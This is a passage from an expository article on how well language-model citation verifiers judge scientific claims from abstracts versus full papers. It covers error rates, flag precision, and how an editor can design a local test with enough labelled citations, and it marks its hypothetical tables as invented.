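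This could explain some of the seven errors DeepSciVerify made when its second stage replaced an NEI verdict. The two-label scores are consistent with 74 test claims, which leaves 17 labeled NEI. The first stage made only four errors among its final verdicts, so at least 13 of the 17 must have reached the second stage. Nine of them kept the NEI label there, so at least four of the seven supposed errors concern claims whose abstracts were judged insufficient.

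If the full text confirms all seven changed verdicts, DeepSciVerify was right on 86 of the 91 claims, or 95%. If the full text confirms none of them and also contains enough evidence to judge the nine claims that kept the NEI label, the figure drops to 70, or 77%. This 18-point range is much larger than the reported gain.

By the same counts, the first stage must have given the labeled answer for at least 70 claims, including its NEI verdicts, but GPT-5.4 gave it for only 67 when tested separately on abstracts. The two runs may have used slightly different abstracts, but a difference of three claims between two runs of one model is nearly as large as the gain credited to the whole system.

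### Letting the model ask for a paper

DeepSciVerify opens the full text whenever the first verdict is NEI. Another approach is to let the model choose when to request the full text. *VERIRAG* (Mohole, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach as a baseline for its own system, using a method based on an earlier technique called FLARE. The model reads snippets from several papers, gives a first verdict and can request one of the papers in full. If it does, it receives that paper along with the snippets and judges the claim again. Another baseline judged the same 100 health claims from snippets alone.

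Across four sets of evidence, the baseline that could request a paper had macro-F1 scores of 0.33, 0.33, 0.32 and 0.49, while the one with only snippets had 0.40, 0.41, 0.49 and 0.48. But the first baseline did better on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.08 and 0.16, and the second between −0.13 and 0.08. Only about five of the 100 claims are valid, so a few verdicts can change either measure considerably.

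The labels are also unsuitable for this purpose because they record whether a claim is valid, regardless of whether a given paper supports it. The claims come from retracted papers, and the first set of evidence contains only those papers. A retracted paper usually supports its own claims, so a model that reads it accurately will often be marked wrong.

Mohole and colleagues' own system uses the full text in another way. A language model reads each paper in advance and completes an 11-point checklist on its methods, covering matters such as missing data and sample size. The verifier then receives these notes with the snippets. This system scored highest, with a macro-F1 of 0.53 to 0.65, but the notes alone don't explain that. Without the formula that weights papers by quality, its score on one set of evidence fell from 0.59 to 0.37, well below the 0.49 of the baseline with only snippets.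 (These are the July 2025 results. Mohole and colleagues revised and retitled the paper that December.)

### Citations labeled against the whole source

*Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models* offers a better comparison because its 250 labels indicate whether the cited article as a whole supports the statement. The models received the title alone, the title and abstract, the title and abstract with three excerpts from the body, or the title and an attached PDF. The table gives the percentage of correct labels overall and separately for the 124 fully supported citations and the 112 unsupported ones.

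| What the model received | GPT-4 Turbo: all | Supported | Unsupported | GPT-4o: all | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 58.8 | 36.3 | 89.3 | 56.0 | 29.8 | 90.2 |
| Title and abstract | 61.6 | 39.5 | 89.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 | 92.0 |
| Title, abstract and excerpts | 70.0 | 62.9 | 83.9 | 58.8 | 34.7 | 86.6 |
| Title and PDF | 67.6 | 55.6 | 84.8 | 68.0 | 58.9 | 83.9 |

With the excerpts, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 29 more of the supported citations than it did with the abstract alone, which would spare a reviewer that many false alarms. However, it also missed six more of the unsupported citations.

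Both models caught about 90% of the unsupported citations from the title alone, so many of these citations must have been easy to catch. One cites a paper on codon usage (how genes encode proteins) for a statement about students in translation classes. A harder set might show a larger benefit from full text on unsupported citations too.

These models are from 2024 and well behind current ones, and some of their errors were not caused by missing evidence. For example, one sentence describes rock layers in East Greenland, East Svalbard and South China, and cites a paper only for South China. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the citation partly supported because the paper did not cover the other two places. More text from the paper would not have helped, since the model judged it against the whole sentence instead of only the part about South China.

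The team also tested verifiers developed for SciFact's task on the same citations, using abstracts, and the verifiers answered NEI for every pair. This is the most direct evidence so far that a verifier can do well on SciFact and be useless on ordinary citations, but the test doesn't show how much of the failure is due to the abstracts and how much to the unfamiliar sentences.

Sarol and colleagues found a smaller benefit on Citation-Integrity, where sentences from the full text raised the micro-F1 of MultiVerS by only three points.

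### Medical questions from systematic reviews

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) wrote 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews. One asks whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than medication does. The correct answer is the reviewers' conclusion, so it stays the same whether a model reads abstracts or full papers. Some weaker models did up to 24.8% better with abstracts alone, while DeepSeek R1 did 4.8% better with full text. Weaker models may be distracted by details in the full text that a stronger model can use.

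The way the questions were chosen favors abstracts. Only 114 of the 329 source papers were available in full. Polzak and colleagues kept a question only if the available texts contained enough numbers to answer it, and they most often dropped one because the abstracts omitted the outcome or its statistics. This excluded many questions that require the full text.

### Labeling the same citations twice

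None of these studies has separate labels for the abstract and the whole paper. Wang and colleagues have done part of this work for claims about amoeba genes. Their set includes 350 pairs in which the PDF is accessible and Llama 3.3 judged the abstract insufficient. Experts could read those papers and record how often the body settles the claim. That would be a good start, but the sample would contain few contradictions because database curators cite papers to support their notes.

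A full experiment would use ordinary citing sentences:

1. Take a random sample of citations whose sources are available in full, and mark which part of each sentence the reference has to support.
2. Have two people label each citation from the abstract alone, and two others label it from the whole paper, including tables and figures. None of them sees another's label.
3. Run each verifier on the abstract, on the abstract plus retrieved passages, and on the whole paper, with the same model and instructions each time.
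4. Score every run against both sets of labels.

Comparing the two sets of labels would already be informative before anyone ran a verifier. Suppose the results for 300 citations were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Paper supports | Paper contradicts | Paper does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract supports | 146 | 2 | 12 |
| Abstract contradicts | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Abstract does neither | 90 | 6 | 34 |

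The abstract and full-text labels match for 188 citations. A verifier with a perfect score on the abstract labels would therefore be right about only 63% of the papers and would catch eight of the 16 contradictions. A program that accepted every citation whose abstract neither supported nor contradicted the claim would be right about 81% of the papers but would flag only nine of the 63 bad citations.

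The experiment needs two people to label each version so that it can measure how much of the mismatch between versions is ordinary disagreement between people. In Citation-Integrity, two annotators who read the same paper probably disagreed on about 41% of the citations. Disagreement of this kind could account for some of the 37% mismatch in the invented example.

Marking what each reference has to support should reduce that disagreement. In DeYoung and colleagues' study, the doctors could search the whole trial report, and their agreement was 0.78 on a scale similar to kappa, probably in part because each question specified the treatment, comparison and outcome. Annotators would also need to know which part of the paper decides the label. Thelwall found that, outside the social sciences and humanities, both abstracts and conclusions tend to state the main result more strongly than the discussion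 does, so an annotator who relied on the conclusion could repeat the abstract's overstatement.

A sample of about 600 citations would usually be enough to detect a five-point difference in a verifier's accuracy between abstract and full text, assuming the full text changes whether its verdict is right for one citation in five. If contradictions are as rare as in Citation-Integrity, only about 18 of the 600 would be contradicted by their source. To measure how much full text helps a verifier catch contradictions, researchers would have to add more contradicted citations and report those results separately.

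## Deciding whether a verifier is ready for use

A journal editor who uses a verifier will want to know how many warnings to expect, how many of them will be mistaken, and how many bad citations it will miss. These numbers depend on the share of citations that are wrong, the share of those that the verifier flags, and the share of sound citations that it flags by mistake. A benchmark can help estimate the last two, but the first has to come from real papers.

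### How often citations are wrong

Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong, with major errors in 11.9%. A quotation here is any statement with a reference, not just text in quotation marks. Baethge and Jergas (2025) repeated the analysis with 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, and estimated that 16.9% were wrong, with major errors in 8.0%. A major error usually means that the source does not back the claim at all. An example of a minor error is "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

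The drop from 25.4% to 16.9% can be explained by a change in how the error rate was calculated, so it isn't evidence that authors have become more careful. Papers quote each reference 1.56 times on average, but many studies divided errors by the number of references, not quotations. Twenty errors among 100 references give an error rate of 20%, but if papers quote those references 156 times, the rate per quotation is 13%. Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing number of quotations for 22 studies. When they did the same for the 28 older studies, the old estimate fell to 17.0%. They also found no trend in the error rate since the 1980s.

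Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. The 24 studies that needed no correction averaged 21.5%, and they think their estimate of 16.9% is more likely too low than too high.

A verifier can't detect all of these errors. About 5% of quotations cite a paper that took the information from another source, so a verifier will find the statement in the cited paper and return "supports".

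Text written by AI may contain more errors. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support in the sources it cited, even with web search. GPT-4o is long out of date, so the figure may be lower for current models.

### From error rates to flags and misses

Suppose a verifier checks 200 citations, of which 40 are wrong. It flags 24 of the wrong ones (60%) and misses 16. It also flags 24 of the 160 sound ones (15%). The editor gets 48 flags, and half of them are mistaken.

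The verifier correctly classifies 24 wrong citations and 136 sound ones, for an accuracy of 80%. A program that never flagged anything would have the same accuracy.

The table shows how the result changes with the error rate. The 30% row matches the figure for GPT-4o, and the 8% row matches the rate of major errors in medical papers.

| Share of citations that are wrong | Wrong citations | Caught | Missed | Sound citations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
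|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 36 | 24 | 21 | 63% |
| 20% | 40 | 24 | 16 | 24 | 50% |
| 8% | 16 | 10 | 6 | 28 | 26% |

The last column follows from a formula, where e is the share of citations that are wrong, r is the share of those that the verifier catches, and f is the share of sound citations that it flags:

share of flags that are right = re/(re + f(1 − e))

If 8% of citations are wrong, three out of four flags are mistaken. For half the flags to be right without the verifier catching more errors, it would have to flag only about 5% of the sound citations instead of 15%.

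Even so, the flags can save a reviewer time. In the first example, checking 48 citations at random would find about 10 errors, while checking the 48 flagged ones finds 24. At an error rate of 8%, the verifier flags about 37 citations and 10 of them are wrong, while the same number of random checks would find about three errors. But the reviewer can't assume the unflagged citations are correct. In the first example, 16 of those 152 are wrong, or about one in ten.

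### Measured rates of detection

The 60% and 15% are invented, but a few studies have measured something similar. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and ran up to 12 AI reviewers on them. The citation errors ranged from slightly altered values to reversed conclusions. The team's own system, Skepthical, which retrieves and reads the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 53.3% in machine learning. Each field had 45 planted citation errors, so these figures have a margin of error of about 13 points.

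No other system found more than 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. One of them, the coding agent Claude Code, could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. But in machine learning, three systems that did not have to read the papers found 58% to 60% of the errors. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had learned much of that literature in training. A verifier may therefore score higher on famous papers than on the obscure or recent ones that a reviewer most needs help with.

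The study also measured false alarms on copies of the papers without planted errors. Only 2.8% of Skepthical's flags in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning were clearly false. These figures can't replace the 15% in the example, which is the share of sound citations that the verifier flags. Skepthical's figures are shares of all its flags, including those about mathematics and numbers.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a test of language models on legal citations, does report that share alongside recall. The models caught nearly all the easy errors, but recall dropped sharply when the citation gave the right case but the wrong page. Recall on the hardest errors in one of the two test sets ranged from 36.5% to 60.6%. Stronger prompts raised recall but produced more false alarms, and no model combined high recall on hard errors with few false alarms. The models often accepted a passage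 just because it was on the same topic.

### What a good score on abstracts is worth

Relying on verifiers that read abstracts can be reasonable because abstracts are nearly always available, whereas Mocan and colleagues could download only 57.6% of cited papers in full, and 35% in biomedicine. If 40 citations in a set of biomedical manuscripts are wrong, a verifier that catches 60% of errors when it has the full paper would catch eight, because it could read only 35% of the papers. A verifier that catches just 30% of errors from abstracts would catch 11. If 57.6% of the full papers were available, the full-paper verifier would catch 14, more than the abstract verifier.

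Abstract-based benchmarks also have more reliable labels. SciFact's annotators agreed with each other far more often than Citation-Integrity's did, so a difference between two verifiers on SciFact is less likely to come from faulty labels. Many authors cite a paper for its main finding, which the abstract usually contains. A tool such as DeepSciVerify can also use the abstract as a first screen and turn to the full text when the abstract isn't enough to judge a claim.

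A verifier that reads only abstracts helps least with the claims that take reviewers longest to check. A reviewer can check a main finding against an abstract in a minute or two. Finding a dose or the result for one group of patients takes much longer, and the abstract often leaves such details out. Baethge and Jergas advise authors not to quote original articles from their abstracts, but an abstract-only verifier can't catch the errors that result when authors ignore this advice.

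The errors in the benchmarks are also unlike real ones. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Qwen-Max had an F1 of 85.6 on SciFact's contradicted claims but 12.4 on real citation errors, given abstracts in both cases. The best model on the real errors, a small one trained on such citations and given sentences from the full text, had an F1 of 29.4. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss 71% of the errors, and 71% of its flags would be mistaken. The real errors include partly supported citations, which are harder to recognize than reversed findings but which an editor would also want to catch.

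Finally, a good score on abstracts is almost no evidence that a verifier can find the right passage in a long paper. An editor can accept this limitation only if the tool will read nothing but abstracts.

Wadden and colleagues called their SciFact system a "research prototype" and warned against using it for any medical decisions. When they tried it on 36 claims about COVID-19, experts judged the evidence it found to be plausible for 23. Sarol and colleagues likewise wrote that citation-checking tools should supplement human judgment. Any overstatement of a verifier's readiness comes from people who treat its benchmark score as an estimate of how it will perform on manuscripts. The score is better suited to shortlisting verifiers to test.

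### Judging MagTrace's citations by their abstracts

Researchers now use abstract-based checks to evaluate other AI systems. *MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026) introduced an agent that searches the literature for a material's magnetic order, the pattern in which its atoms' magnetic moments line up. The agent reads free full texts and cites sources for each answer. To score these citations, Sun and Peng had a language model compare each claim with the cited paper's abstract, so that the check would be equally strict for free and paywalled papers.

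| How the model answered | Citations with an abstract | Contradicted by the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 122 | 21 (17%) |
| From the abstracts found in one search | 1,274 | 65 (5%) |
| As MagTrace, with repeated searches and full texts | 550 | 36 (7%) |

Claude Sonnet 5 gave all the answers and the same judge checked them, so the comparison is good evidence that searching the literature makes contradicted citations less common. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between MagTrace and answers from memory runs from 2 to 20 points. The difference between MagTrace and the single search could be due to chance.

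But the figures don't show that 93% of MagTrace's citations are correct. For some citations, the abstract neither supported nor contradicted the claim. Papers without an abstract aren't counted, and a claim that only the full text contradicts can pass the check.

This last problem affects the details that make MagTrace useful. A full description of a magnetic order includes a propagation vector, a set of numbers that describes how the pattern repeats through the crystal. When the model had only abstracts, it left out the vector in 85% of its answers, probably because few abstracts contain it. MagTrace left it out in 50%. An abstract that doesn't give the vector can't show whether MagTrace copied it correctly. For the material FePS<sub>3</sub>, the model answering from memory always named the right type of order but gave the wrong vector. If the abstract of a cited paper mentioned only the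 type, the judge could not have detected the error.

The check also favors answers based on abstracts alone, because the judge reads the same kind of text as the model. MagTrace's claims come partly from full texts, so some may be correct even if the abstract does not support them.

Sun and Peng labeled 31 hard cases by hand and found that the judge was wrong on eight, most often because it accepted a specific pattern when the abstract described the order only in general terms. An earlier version, whose input did not specify which material the claim was about, had been wrong on 19. The judge should do better on ordinary cases, but nobody has measured how much better.

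### How to run a local test

An editor or a software team can test a verifier on their own manuscripts. The following procedure requires a lot of reading but no special equipment.

1. **Define an error and set a minimum.** Decide whether minor errors and secondary sources count, and what will happen to a flagged citation. A tool that suggests citations for a reviewer to check can afford more false alarms than one that sends manuscripts back to authors. Set the lowest acceptable recall and the highest acceptable rate of false alarms before seeing any results.
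2. **Sample real citations.** Draw them at random from recent manuscripts of the kind the verifier will check, without favoring suspicious ones. Count each citing statement separately, even when several cite the same reference. Set aside some extra citations for choosing the settings, such as whether "partially supported" counts as a flag. Sun and Peng set several of their scoring rules after reading the answers, which a separate set would have avoided.
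3. **Get the cited papers.** Use a library where necessary, so that the sample isn't limited to free papers. Keep a separate record of the papers that the verifier can obtain by itself.
4. **Have two people label each citation from the whole paper.** They should work independently, include tables and figures, and not see the verifier's verdict. For each citation, they mark the evidence, the severity of any error, and whether the abstract alone would have been enough. A third person settles disagreements. Close agreement is possible, since the seven quotation studies that reported kappa averaged 0.73.
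5. **Test each stage and then the whole.** Run the verifier on the marked passages, then on the complete papers supplied by hand, and finally on the manuscripts with no help. The drop from the first run to the second is the cost of having to find the evidence, and the drop in the third includes papers it can't download.
6. **Report every outcome for wrong and sound citations separately.** Give results for major and minor errors too, and count papers that the verifier could not obtain.

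Here are invented results for 550 citations, with a verifier that could obtain about 60% of the papers:

| | Flagged | Passed | Paper not obtained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 34 | 22 | 37 | 93 |
| Sound citations | 41 | 233 | 183 | 457 |

The verifier caught 34 of the 56 wrong citations it could check (61%), but only 37% of all 93 wrong citations, which is the figure that matters to the editor. It flagged 15% of the sound citations it could check, and 45% of the citations it flagged were wrong.

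Reading only the flagged citations, as Jin and colleagues did for clinical guidelines, saves time. It shows how many flags are right, but not how many errors the verifier missed.

### Choosing the sample size

Recall depends only on the wrong citations, so the sample has to contain enough of them. The number of errors needed for a given margin is:

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r)/m²

Here r is the expected recall, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the standard value for 95% confidence. For a recall of 60% with a margin of 10 points, n is 3.84 × 0.24/0.01, or about 93 wrong citations. If 17% of citations are wrong, the sample needs 93/0.17, or about 550 citations, to include that many wrong ones.

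| Margin of error for recall | Errors needed | Citations needed if 17% are wrong | Citations needed if 8% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 41 | 240 | 510 |
| 10 points | 93 | 550 | 1,160 |
| 5 points | 369 | 2,170 | 4,610 |

With the 40 errors in the earlier example, the estimated recall would therefore be 60% plus or minus 15 points, so the true figure could be as low as 45%. An editor who needs a recall of at least 50% should judge the verifier by the lower end of that range.

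Estimating the false-alarm rate requires no extra citations, because there are far more sound citations than unsound ones. With 457 sound citations, a rate of 15% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

The sample may need to be larger for two reasons. Papers that the verifier can't obtain reduce the number of errors it can check, so in the invented results the 61% has a margin of 13 points instead of 10. Citations from the same manuscript also tend to be alike, since a careless author may make several mistakes. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the number of citations taken from each manuscript and ρ is how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.05, a sample of 550 grows to about 800 with ten citations per manuscript, but only to about 580 with two.

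If two readers each need 15 minutes per citation, labeling 550 citations takes 275 hours. A team without that much time could label 240 and accept a wider margin of error. It could also plant errors in sound citations, as Zubeldia and colleagues did, to get as many errors as it needs. The planted errors should include exaggerations and claims about details in the body of the paper, not just reversed findings. The team should report recall on planted errors separately, because real ones may be harder to catch.

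The labeled citations can be reused when the supplier replaces the verifier's language model, since the new model can change both recall and false alarms. Keeping the labels private prevents them from entering the next model's training data.
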